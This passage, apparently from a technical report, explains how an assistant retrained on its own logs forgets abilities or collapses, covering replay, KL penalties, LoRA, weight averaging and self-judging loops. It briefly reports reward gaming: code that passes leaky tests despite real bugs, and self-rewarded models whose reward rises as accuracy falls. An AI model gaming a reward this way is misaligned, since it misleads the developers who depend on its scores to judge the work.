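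Training uses compute most efficiently at 7 to 20 tokens per weight, but models designed to run on little compute may have been trained on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight. If the shop picks one of these models, it may lose some old abilities however carefully the shop trains it.

Marek and colleagues also fine-tuned models at different learning rates until they all reached the same loss on Spanish. Lower rates reduced forgetting, with or without replay, but once the rate was low enough, halving it doubled the number of steps without further benefit. Mixing replayed text into every batch let the researchers use a high rate and reach the target loss much sooner, without the forgetting that a high rate otherwise causes. Replay adds work to each step, but the reduction in steps can offset it.

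Most of these models had no more than 46 million weights, and most learned only one new task. Only the Verilog test used a model with a billion weights, so the capacity results in particular show what can go wrong but don't give a threshold the shop could apply to its own model.

### Which outputs to replay

Text generated without a request may be a poor choice for protecting a chat model's older abilities, because its users always make requests. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) tested this in *InstructReplay* by teaching new facts to three chat models, each with roughly 3 or 4 billion weights. The facts came from engineering documents and from biomedical articles published after the models' release, with 9,600 short-answer questions for each subject.

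Ordinary fine-tuning taught the models the facts but made their responses much shorter. On a test of following instructions, the median response fell from 190 words to 20. One prompt asked for a letter, all in lowercase, urging a friend to vote. Before fine-tuning, SmolLM3 wrote a proper letter; afterward, it wrote one sentence that began with a capital. Its score on the instruction-following test fell from 71% to 9%. Yet scores on MMLU, which the researchers measured from the probabilities the models gave to each option, changed by less than three points. This fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning can hide an ability without erasing it.

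To protect older abilities, each original model generated one answer to each of 9,600 general requests covering instructions, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation. During fine-tuning, a KL penalty kept the fine-tuned model close to the original on those answers. The table gives averages over the three models and two subjects, in percentage points.

| Method | Gain on new facts | Average loss on five older abilities |
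|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| LoRA | 5.1 | 13.7 |
| KL penalty on the new answers | 14.0 | 20.6 |
| KL penalty on text generated without a request | 15.6 | 9.2 |
| KL penalty on the model's answers to general requests | 15.5 | 2.4 |

The same penalty worked far better when it applied to the situations in which people use the model. When Shi and colleagues used the ordinary loss, the average drop was 3.1 points if they replayed the model's own answers, but 7.5 points if they replayed a dataset's ready-made answers to the same requests. The idea of generating text without a request came from Marek and colleagues, but Shi and colleagues used their own training settings, so the comparison doesn't test the whole earlier method.

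For the shop, this suggests a replay set of general requests in several languages and subjects. The current assistant would answer these requests before each update. Requests from the shop's own log would mainly protect the assistant's skill at discussing furniture.

Replaying a model's own answers also preserves its errors. If the replay set contains a question about returning a mattress that the old assistant answered wrongly, the KL penalty will make it harder to train the model to give the right answer. The shop should remove from the replay set any topic it is trying to correct, which again requires knowing where the assistant is wrong.

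### Wrong labels in the replay store

Replaying stored examples with their original labels also repeats any errors in those labels. Suppose the shop stores 500 conversations, 50 of them with a wrong answer, and replays them all every night. After 30 nights, the model has trained 30 times on each stored wrong answer, but only once on a wrong answer that appeared in a single night's log. A store also holds few examples of each topic. If it contains five conversations about deliveries and three are wrong, replay will damage the model's ability to answer delivery questions, which it was meant to protect.

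*SEED* (2026), which concerns software for detecting malware, reports that mislabeled examples in the replay store significantly lowered performance because replay repeatedly trained the model on them. Labels for new malware become more accurate as analysts learn more, so the researchers waited before storing examples, testing delays of one, three and eleven months. The shop could likewise store a conversation about returns only after the period for returning the item has passed. This delay does less harm than delaying new training data, because preserving old abilities doesn't require the latest examples.

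Filtering stored examples by loss is harder than filtering new data. In *EARL*, Millunzi, Bonicelli and colleagues trained image models on a sequence of tasks with 40% of the labels wrong. Loss differed between wrong and correct labels among new examples, but the difference stayed close to zero among stored ones, because the model had rehearsed them so often that it had memorized the wrong labels too.

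Their solution is to let the model forget on purpose:

1. For one pass through the new data, training stops replaying the store.
2. The loss on stored examples with wrong labels then rises faster than the loss on correct ones, since nothing else the model has learned supports a wrong label.
3. While replay is off, the method updates the store. It leaves out new examples with the highest loss and is more likely to discard current-task examples whose loss is high.
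4. It restores the weights from before the pause and resumes replay for the next pass.

The method reverses the rule for examples from earlier tasks. It assumes that it has already removed their errors, so it keeps the examples with high loss, which are probably the unusual cases that a small store most needs.

The table shows accuracy over all tasks at the end of training, with and without this cleaning. The text data came from six language-understanding tasks, and the images from 100 categories in ten groups.

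| Data | Wrong labels | Ordinary replay | Replay with EARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 20%, random | 64.4 | 69.6 |
| Text | 40%, random | 54.9 | 63.0 |
| Images | None | 50.1 | 49.8 |
| Images | 40%, random | 22.2 | 40.4 |
| Images | 40%, similar categories confused | 20.9 | 30.3 |
| Images | 40%, errors by people | 34.7 | 38.5 |
| Images | 35%, errors by another model | 39.3 | 41.0 |

On text with 40% wrong labels, the share of correct labels in the store rose from 64% to 90%. Cleaning did almost no harm when the labels were already correct, but the improvement was much smaller for errors that people or another model had made. Measurements by Millunzi and colleagues suggest a likely reason. When models that had learned wrong labels then trained on other data, they typically forgot random errors after about 16 passes but kept another model's errors for about 39. Plausible mistakes, such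 as the mattress answer, are harder to remove.

Replay helped a lot even when some of the stored examples were mislabeled. With 20% of the text labels wrong, the model scored 64.4 with replay and 14.9 without it. These tests exaggerate the benefit because each category appeared in only one task, so without replay the model never saw it again. Still, they suggest that developers shouldn't give up replay just because they can't clean the stored data.

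*Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* (2026) also looks at neighboring examples when deciding what to replay, because a rising loss could mean either that the model is forgetting a correct example or that the label is wrong. This improved three replay methods when the noise was moderate or high, but all of that noise was random. *ErrorEraser* (2025) identifies likely errors from the data's distribution, then tries to erase what the model has learned from them. None of this research tests a log in which nearly all similar examples have the same wrong label.

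The adaptive replay that Lu and colleagues propose could increase the harm from wrong labels in the stored data. It replays an example more often if its loss stays high, and an example with a wrong label that contradicts everything else the model has learned is likely to have a high loss.

### Training on the model's current answers

RL usually causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, even without replay. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on three new tasks: following instructions, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. For supervised fine-tuning, a larger model wrote the answers and the researchers kept only the correct ones. For RL, the model wrote its own answers and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage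 points. A negative loss means the other abilities improved.

| Model and new task | Gain, supervised | Loss elsewhere, supervised | Gain, RL | Loss elsewhere, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
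| Qwen2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

*RL's Razor* found the same difference when it taught Qwen2.5 3B mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools. Both studies attribute it to on-policy data. Removing the KL penalty from RL had little effect in most of Chen and colleagues' experiments, and a simpler RL algorithm without GRPO's comparison between answers caused about as little forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, training only on the current model's correct answers, without penalizing wrong ones, gave results similar to full RL.

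The proposed reason is that a task usually has many good solutions, and on-policy training finds one close to what the model already does. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.3, another correct answer with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Training on its own correct answers moves those probabilities toward 0.75 and 0.25, which keeps their three-to-one ratio. *RL's Razor* proves that, of all the distributions that give only correct answers, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original model. The divergence here is log(1/0.4), or about 0.92. Supervised training on a dataset that always uses the rarer correct answer leads to the same accuracy, but with a divergence of log(1/0.1), or about 2.30.

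If this explanation is right, supervised fine-tuning should cause just as little forgetting when its targets are close to what the model already outputs. *RL's Razor* tested this by training a small image network to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so any even digit was a correct label for a 4. Supervised training on the correct labels that required the least change caused less forgetting than RL.

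### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

*RL's Razor* goes further and proposes as a law that the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task, determines how much a model forgets. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the experiment with digits and 71% in language models. The law would let the shop estimate forgetting by measuring the divergence on its own log, without testing arithmetic or French.

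Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship between divergence and forgetting than *RL's Razor* did, with a correlation of 0.52 over all their models, methods and tasks. This means a straight line explains about 27% of the variation, whereas *RL's Razor* fitted a curve. A curved relationship could therefore account for part of the disagreement.

Divergence can't account for all of the forgetting, because in some of Chen and colleagues' results a larger divergence came with less forgetting. When Qwen2.5 1.5B learned the knowledge task from its own initial answers, the divergence was 3.0 and the model lost 14.0 points elsewhere. When it learned arithmetic through RL, the divergence was 34.9 and it lost 0.9 points. The same divergence evidently goes with different amounts of forgetting on different tasks, perhaps partly because longer answers allow more divergence to accumulate. Within a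 single task, though, RL had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting.

The shop could reasonably use KL divergence to compare several updates trained on the same log, and be suspicious of any update with a much higher divergence than the others. KL divergence would still be a better warning than how far the weights moved, which explained at most 58% of the variation in the digit experiment. But a fixed limit on divergence could allow a harmful update on one topic and block a harmless one on another.

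### Why old logs lose this advantage

Chen and colleagues found that models still forgot a lot when fine-tuned on their own logged answers. Each model answered the training questions once, before training, and was then fine-tuned on its correct answers. Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after learning the knowledge task this way, more than it lost with a larger model's answers. When the researchers had the models generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent, and accuracy on the new task matched or exceeded that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

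A fixed set of answers matches the model only at the beginning. Suppose last month's assistant opened most replies with a greeting, and this month's version does so 5% of the time. Each greeting in the old log now pulls the model back toward greeting users with a strength of 0.95, even if the answer that follows is correct. A log can also contain answers from several earlier versions or from another company's model, in which case it was never on-policy.

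The shop can ask the current assistant to answer the old requests again, but the customers reacted only to the old answers. A judge or reward model has to score the new ones, which introduces errors. Alternatively, the shop can collect and use the log quickly, as Cursor does, but this requires enough users to fill a large batch within hours. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the data don't have to match the model at every step, so a daily cycle with small updates may keep much of the benefit, though they didn't test one on user logs.

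On-policy training can also cause forgetting. In a simplified simulation by Chen and colleagues, a model trained with RL began to forget when the new behavior was very different from anything it already did. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* found that RL can also make a model lose abilities within the task it is being trained on, which replay doesn't always fix.

### Whether LoRA reduces forgetting

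LoRA can change the weights only in a limited number of directions, which should limit forgetting. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) supports this for programming. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, a fully fine-tuned model scored 0.545 on tests of older abilities, and one trained with LoRA scored 0.617. After training on mathematical text, the scores were almost equal, at 0.613 for full fine-tuning and 0.616 for LoRA.

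*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, which suggests that LoRA doesn't forget less simply because it learns less. But at high learning rates, LoRA forgot more. The paper links this to "intruder dimensions", strong new directions in the weights that don't resemble any in the original model.

Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot more, which is harder to reconcile with these results. Their model had 205 million weights, far fewer than the models people normally use LoRA for, which may matter. It learned from mathematical text at a low learning rate, the same for every method. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, LoRA forgot about half as much as ordinary fine-tuning but learned only a third as much, so it lost 2.7 points of older ability for each point gained, compared with 1.8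 for ordinary fine-tuning. With replay of the model's own answers, the loss was below 0.2 points for each point gained.

The results are probably mixed because LoRA limits the form of the update without accounting for which changes would harm old abilities. Its practical advantages are that it needs less memory to train and that the developer can remove the added weights to get the original model back. To protect old abilities while learning as much as possible, the shop should combine LoRA with replay or at least compare the two.

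### Penalizing changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes it costly to move the weights that old abilities depend on. The loss becomes

L_total = L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where λ again sets the strength of the penalty, wᵢ* is the old value of weight i, and Fᵢ measures its importance. To calculate Fᵢ, the developer runs the old model on old material and averages the squared gradient of the log-probability of its outputs with respect to that weight. If a small change in the weight would alter the outputs a lot, Fᵢ is large. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the loss if Fᵢ is 10, but only 0.0005 if Fᵢ is 0.1. Training therefore makes most of its changes in the less important weights.

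The developer needs old material only once, to calculate the importance values, and can then delete it. That could suit a company that isn't allowed to keep customer conversations. But with full fine-tuning, the developer has to store an importance value and an old value for every weight, which takes a lot of memory for a model with billions of weights.

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) avoids most of this overhead by applying a similar penalty only to LoRA's added weights. When the original data are unavailable, the method estimates the importance of these weights from substitute data. It reduced forgetting by about 4 percentage points compared with ordinary LoRA. A stronger penalty preserved more of the model's older abilities but made new learning slower or less complete. More varied substitute data gave better protection.

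The usual version of the penalty treats each weight separately, so it penalizes two changes even when their effects would cancel out. In the two-weight model, satisfying both cases requires one weight to rise and the other to fall. With the penalty at λ = 1, training stops at (2, 1), where both predictions are wrong by 1. Replaying the old case would lead training to the correct solution, (3, −1). The digit experiment in *RL's Razor* suggests that this limitation is real, since changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well than changes in the outputs, even after the researchers adjusted for importance.

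### Averaging old and new weights

Weight averaging is the simplest of these methods because it needs no change to training. After fine-tuning, the developer combines the two versions of each weight:

w = (1 − α) · w_old + α · w_new

Setting α to 0 gives the old model, and setting it to 1 gives the new one. Suppose the old model is at the minimum of the old loss, the new model is at the minimum of the new loss, and both losses grow with the square of the distance from their minimum. Halfway between the models, the old loss has risen by only a quarter of its full increase, while the new loss has fallen by three quarters of its full decrease. In the two-weight model, for example, the old loss at the halfway point is 0.5 instead of 2, and the new loss has fallen from 2 to 0.5.

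Real losses are less regular, so an average can be worse than either model. Averaging can also reach only solutions that lie between the two models, which rules out (3, −1). But it takes almost no computing power, so the shop could try several values of α after a single training run. To choose among them, it would need to test both the older abilities and the new task.

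## What happens over many rounds

A small drop in quality in one round of training can grow in later rounds, because each version of a model is trained on logs from the previous version. Suppose one night's training makes the furniture shop's assistant slightly worse. The next day's log then contains more failures and fewer successes. If the judge accepts the same fraction of failures as before, more of them enter the training set, and the next version is likely to be worse again. The same loop can also improve the model, since a better assistant produces cleaner data for the next version.

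### When a decline feeds on itself

For a model with success rate s, the ratio of correct to wrong accepted examples is again s/(1 − s) × T/F, where T and F are the shares of successes and failures that the judge accepts. Modeling the loop over several rounds also requires an assumption about how the precision of one round's data affects the model's success rate in the next.

The simplest assumption is that the model imitates its accepted examples perfectly, so its next success rate equals the fraction of those examples that are real successes. Each round then multiplies the odds of success by T/F. If the judge is eight times as likely to accept a success as a failure (T/F = 8), a model that succeeds at 10% of its tasks rises to 47% after one round and 88% after two. On this assumption, no judge with T greater than F can cause a collapse. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion for RL.

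A collapse therefore needs some further source of harm. Wrong examples might do more damage than correct ones do good, or each update might erase part of what the model could already do. A second assumption allows for this:

next success rate = s + 0.5 × (precision − 0.8)

The result can't go below 0 or above 1. Training now helps the model if precision is above 80% and harms it if precision is below that, so one wrong example cancels four correct ones. Both constants are invented for illustration. The table follows two copies of the shop's assistant with the same judge, for which T/F is 8. A bad update has left one copy with a success rate of 40% and the other with 30%.

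| Round | Success rate, first copy | Precision | Success rate, second copy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 84% | 30% | 77% |
| 2 | 42% | 85% | 29% | 76% |
| 3 | 45% | 87% | 27% | 75% |
| 4 | 48% | 88% | 24% | 72% |
| 5 | 52% | 90% | 20% | 67% |
| 6 | 57% | 91% | 13% | 55% |
| 7 | 63% | 93% | 1% | 9% |

The break-even point is a success rate of one third, where this judge's precision is exactly 80%. The first copy starts above it and recovers, while the second starts below it and collapses. In each of the first three rounds, the second copy loses only one to three points, which the shop could easily mistake for noise. A judge with a T/F of 16 would lower the break-even point to 20%, and both copies would recover. Once the success rate reaches zero, no judge can help, because the log contains no correct answers to accept. Rad and colleagues' theory has the same limit, since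 RL can't make an answer more common if the model never produces it.

The second assumption may be too pessimistic for some kinds of training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied RL with software tests that passed too many faulty programs but still favored correct ones. The share of faulty programs among the accepted ones didn't grow in any of the three families it tested, even when training ran twice as long. In one family, it slowly fell. But the errors mostly persisted, and close to half of the undeserved reward went to code with real bugs.

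### Up to a year of nightly training

Most studies of self-training measure one or a few rounds, but Kongsilp measured up to 365, in 127 runs that differed mainly in who chose the training examples. In 115 of those runs, a model with 0.6 billion weights worked in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where it read a customer's request, searched for products and bought one. Its score, out of 100, was how closely its purchases matched the requests, averaged over 50 tasks kept out of training. Before training, the model scored about 13.

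Kongsilp compared five kinds of judge. One of them, a separate small model that reads the customer's reaction, went through three versions.

| Judge | What the judge uses | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The benchmark's own score for the purchase | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The kind of reaction the simulated customer chose to give, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and what it bought | 27.0 |
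| The model itself, with the customer's words | The same, plus what the customer said | 23.1 |
| Separate reader, first version | The request and the customer's reaction | 39.7 |
| Separate reader, second version | The same | 22.5 |
| Separate reader, third version | The same | 45.1 |
| No judge and no training | | 14.2 |

The scores come from several experiments. In those with the second and third versions of the reader, the customer was more realistic and might politely thank the model for a failed attempt or reply vaguely.

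When the true outcome was the judge (Kongsilp calls this the oracle), the model reached about 62 within a week and stayed there. One such run lasted a year and stayed between 55 and 64 after the first two weeks.

Models that judged their own attempts learned almost as quickly and then lost most of what they had gained. They averaged 55 on day 7, or 45 if they also received customer feedback, and all nine runs had declined by day 14. Kongsilp ran five more models of the second kind for a year. Their average peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5, with three of the five models at zero. Different LoRA designs, such as one that froze the older adapters and kept adding new ones, didn't prevent the decline.

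With the separate reader, the model took longer to learn anything because so few attempts were accepted. The reader's first version approved at most seven in two weeks, yet four of the five models ended between 34 and 59, so a handful of correct examples was evidently enough to teach the shop's basic routine.

A few wrong labels could also ruin a model. With the second version of the reader, two of the five models reached 55 and 57, but the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. Each of those three had trained on one to three failed attempts for which the customer had thanked it. In one case, the customer wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing, and the customer thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave this reaction the top score, with a confidence of 0.92.

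The training procedure made such mistakes worse. It counted each step of an attempt as a separate example, so a failed attempt that used all 15 permitted steps could weigh about as much as four successful purchases. When Kongsilp counted each attempt once and trained only after five new examples had arrived, two of five models still collapsed.

The third version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it mislabeled 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, compared with 15.8% for the second version. It also missed more real approval, recognizing 59% of plain acceptances instead of 70%. Four of its five models scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth collapsed after training on a single polite give-up on the first night.

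Those four then declined to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60, although 90% to 98% of their training examples were correct. These models received only about two new examples a day, compared with 20 for the models whose judge had access to the true outcome. Two a day may be too few, although the models in the earlier experiment had even fewer and kept their gains, at least for two weeks. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting the true-outcome judge to two examples a day.

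Repetition may have contributed. The replay store held roughly 40 to 50 accepted attempts. If the judge accepts 20 a day, each attempt leaves the store after about two days, but at two a day it stays for about three weeks, and the model trains on it every night. The model's behavior changes during that time, so the older examples are no longer on-policy. If this is the cause, a developer with few good examples should train less often or take fewer steps instead of keeping the same nightly schedule.

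### When the customer can't see the result

In the other 12 runs, models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights practiced customer service on τ²-bench for 30 days, with Gemini 3 Flash playing the customer. They practiced only airline and retail tasks, but the exam also included telecom tasks. The judge was either the true outcome or the third version of the reader. The table shows the percentage of exam tasks completed on the first and last day, averaged over three runs.

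| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, true outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 |
| 1.7 billion, reader | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 |
| 0.6 billion, true outcome | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 |
| 0.6 billion, reader | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 |

Because the customers couldn't see the company's database, 80% of the examples the reader accepted were failures, and the larger models that learned from them collapsed. One larger model's success rate on its practice tasks fell from 17% during the first five days to under 1% three weeks later, while its conversations grew from about 15 turns to 22. This is close to what one would expect from the second column of success rates in the shop's example. The smaller models held up better in the two subjects they practiced, probably because the reader accepted few examples from them.

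The models also got worse at telecom when every training example was correct. About three quarters of those examples came from airline tasks because the small models succeeded at them more often, even though retail had more than twice as many tasks to practice. A perfect judge can't prevent this imbalance. If the furniture shop's assistant answers equal numbers of questions about deliveries and returns, and gets 60% and 20% of them right, 75% of the correct answers concern deliveries. Training on them further improves its answers about deliveries, which makes the next training set more lopsided. The shop could draw equal numbers from each topic, but it would have to discard most of its correct delivery answers or repeat the few about returns.

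The evidence for this narrowing is suggestive at best. The exams were small, and Kongsilp treats changes of less than about 10 points as noise, including the fall in retail. But telecom scores fell in all six runs with correct examples, by more than 10 points in four of them. No model went through the 30 days without training, so each model can be compared only with its own starting score.

### How far the results carry

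Over the first two weeks in WebShop, the larger the share of failures among a model's training examples, the lower its final score tended to be. Across 97 runs the rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share of failures always went with a lower score. Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces almost nothing but failures, so a judge that makes any mistakes will accept mostly failures. Much of it also reflects differences between judges. The correlation was −0.61 without the runs judged by the true outcome, and it was weak among the self-judging models.

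The first night gives better evidence, because all the models start with about the same ability. Of the 20 models trained with some version of the reader in the main experiments, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, one never received any examples and ended at 6, and the rest ended at 28 or above. A first night had at most six accepted attempts, so one failure could make up most of the training. A company that trains on thousands of conversations at a time wouldn't be this vulnerable to a single bad label, though a whole category of bad labels could have a similar effect.

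The models were tiny, and the main thing they learned was simply to complete a purchase. Before training, they bought something on only 19% of the WebShop exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of training with the true outcome as judge, they bought something on 99%, but the purchases were no better, with an average match of 63 compared with 67 before. When the models collapsed, they stopped completing purchases. A single habit like this is presumably easier to learn, and to lose, than the ability to explain a returns policy.

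All the customers were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the ones in WebShop. The third version of the reader isn't independent of them, because Kongsilp built it after seeing the second version fail, and its labeling guide included a reaction almost identical to the thanks in the loafers case. Its success in WebShop may therefore overstate how well it would read real customers.

The WebShop runs differed in training method as well as in judge. When any judge except the true outcome rejected an attempt, the model tried once more with a hint. If the judge accepted the second attempt, it became a training example, and the two attempts formed a preference pair for DPO. The true-outcome runs had no second attempts or preference pairs, so some of the decline under the other judges might come from DPO. Kongsilp didn't run the comparison that would show whether it did.

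Larger models may be better judges of their own work. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), models trained on answers to logic puzzles, which they had checked themselves. They checked each answer several times, and the method kept only those on which enough verdicts agreed. One round improved the models' accuracy, especially for those with 4 and 12 billion weights, and a 4-billion-weight model also became better at checking. Kongsilp's models improved in their first rounds too, so improvement after one round doesn't show that a larger model would avoid the later decline.

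Some results with real people are more encouraging. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) reports that a model improved over a long deployment by learning from implicit feedback from the people it worked with, without annotators. The task was designed to show a strong effect with little data, so the result shows that such learning can work over several rounds, but not how often it does.

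### Models that confirm their own errors

Researchers noticed the problem with models judging their own outputs well before chatbots. In pseudo-labeling, a network trains on a few labeled examples, predicts labels for many unlabeled ones, and then trains on its predictions. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) defines confirmation bias as overfitting to the network's own wrong labels. For example, an image network that labels some wolves as dogs will train on those labels and become more confident in the mistake.

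Label errors can stall a model's improvement without making it collapse. *Enhancing Self-Training Methods* (Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues, 2023) describes how a "student" network repeatedly learns a "teacher" network's mistakes, so that performance stops improving after a few rounds. One remedy is to guarantee a minimum number of correctly labeled examples in every batch. Otherwise, if only 500 of the 50,000 images in a standard collection are labeled, a random batch of 100 contains on average one labeled image and 99 with predicted labels. The furniture shop could similarly include some answers checked against the returns policy in every training batch.

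He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain mathematically how a language model confirms its own errors. In one common method, the model answers a question many times and earns a reward whenever it gives its most common answer. Let m be the probability of that answer. If the model fully optimizes this reward in each round, with a KL penalty of strength β, then

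next m/(1 − m) = e^(1/β) × m/(1 − m)

The odds of the most common answer grow by the same factor each round, whether or not the answer is right. Suppose the factor is 2 and the shop's assistant gives the wrong mattress policy in 50 conversations out of 60. Over three rounds, the wrong answer's share rises from 83% to 91%, 95% and then 98%. Real training steps are smaller but move in the same direction. This resembles the earlier formula, in which each round multiplied the odds of success by T/F, but here the multiplier raises the odds of whatever answer the model already gives most often.

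He and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 1.7-billion-weight model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding the most common answer worked as well as rewarding the correct one. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They tried five rewards based on the model's own agreement or confidence, and tuned four settings for each. The model eventually got worse under nearly every combination, and even with the most stable setup it collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Some rewards made the answers too short, and others made them repetitive.

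*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found the same rise and fall. Models trained on their own majority answers roughly doubled their initial scores and peaked after 400 to 600 steps, while models trained on true answers continued to improve. Stopping at the peak avoids the collapse, but the reward is still rising at that point, so the developer needs an outside measure to recognize the peak.

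A model that collapses in one subject may or may not get worse at others. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared models before and after they collapsed during mathematics training. Models rewarded for confidence also got worse at coding and on a broad test of knowledge. Models rewarded for matching their own most common answer hardly changed on these tests, perhaps because they had learned to attach the same wrong final answer to otherwise normal reasoning.

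Surprisingly, training on wrong answers sometimes helps. He et al. trained models separately on six problems where the answer with the highest reward was mostly wrong. The models became more confident in those errors but also began to answer two unrelated problems correctly. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) suggests looking at whole batches to understand such results. If the errors on different problems push the weights in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, and the remaining update is close to what correct answers would produce. If the errors push in the same direction, as the shop's wrong mattress answers probably do, they add up.

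### Whether training on model output causes collapse

A model can also deteriorate when nobody judges its output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a process in which each generation's output pollutes the training data of the next. Rare material disappears first. In the late stage, the models produce a narrow range of text that bears little resemblance to the original data.

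The simplest cause is sampling. Suppose one in 1,000 of the shop's conversations is about piano stools, and the shop trains each new model only on 1,000 conversations written by the previous one. The chance that none of them is about piano stools is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model never learns about piano stools, and no later model can either. Shumailov and colleagues prove that, without fresh data, a simple model of this kind eventually produces only one output. Errors also arise when a model can't represent the original data exactly or when the training method doesn't find the best fit.

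In its main experiment, "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" fine-tuned a 125-million-weight model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, and trained the next generation on the replacement. The model trained on real text had a perplexity of 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. When later generations trained on none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth model after the original continued with a list of jackrabbits in different colors. When each generation kept a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

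Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers usually add new data to their old data rather than replace it. They trained small language models on children's stories, and each generation wrote a new set of stories of the same size. The models got worse with every round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed as good or improved slightly when they trained on all the stories so far, including the originals.

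Their mathematical explanation uses a simple linear model. When each dataset replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total after n rounds is proportional to n. When data accumulate, the new data in round i make up only 1/i of the total, and their contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/i². The total is then proportional to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds 1.65. After ten rounds, the error is 10 units with replacement and about 1.55 with accumulation. The size of the dataset isn't the whole explanation. If the developer discards the old data but generates a larger synthetic dataset each time, the error grows more slowly but without limit.

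Accumulating data across rounds does not always prevent degradation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that a model of human faces still got slowly worse and stopped producing details such as glasses. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites research arguing that accumulation only delays collapse, and that developers may need to add fresh real data in every round. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), accumulation can also leave a model worse than one trained on the real data alone, because so much of the data ends up synthetic. If every round adds as much text as the original dataset held, the original text is a tenth of the total after nine rounds. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) derives which mixtures and sample sizes make repeated training improve simple language models. Researchers disagree partly because some count any lasting loss as collapse, while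 others count only a loss that grows without limit.

The shop has an advantage over these experiments because its customers write new questions every day. The model writes only the answers, so piano stools will stay in the log as long as customers keep asking about them. Shumailov and colleagues expect records of real people's interactions with language models to become more valuable for this reason.

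Keeping old data doesn't correct wrong labels. The proof that accumulation limits the error concerns random errors, so it doesn't cover a mistake the assistant repeats every month, such as the wrong mattress policy. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related risk, in which models that select their own training data tend to pick outputs that match errors already in their weights.

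### What a judge with outside information can add

An outside judge that filters a model's training data can stop a collapse if it has information the model lacks, but over many rounds the model may also acquire the judge's errors. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a linear model that repeatedly generates data, discards what the judge rejects and trains on the rest. The model eventually converges on what the judge treats as correct. If the judge is slightly wrong, performance improves at first and may then decline.

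Suppose deliveries take 10 days, the shop's assistant gives an estimate of 6, and the judge's estimate is 11. If each round moves the assistant's estimate halfway to the judge's, the assistant's estimates are 6, 8.5, 9.75, 10.4 and 10.7 days, approaching 11. Its error shrinks from 4 days to a quarter of a day in two rounds and then grows toward one day. An assistant that started at 9.5 days would end up less accurate than it began. In Yi and colleagues' theory, a stricter judge changes how fast the model reaches the end point but not the end point itself.

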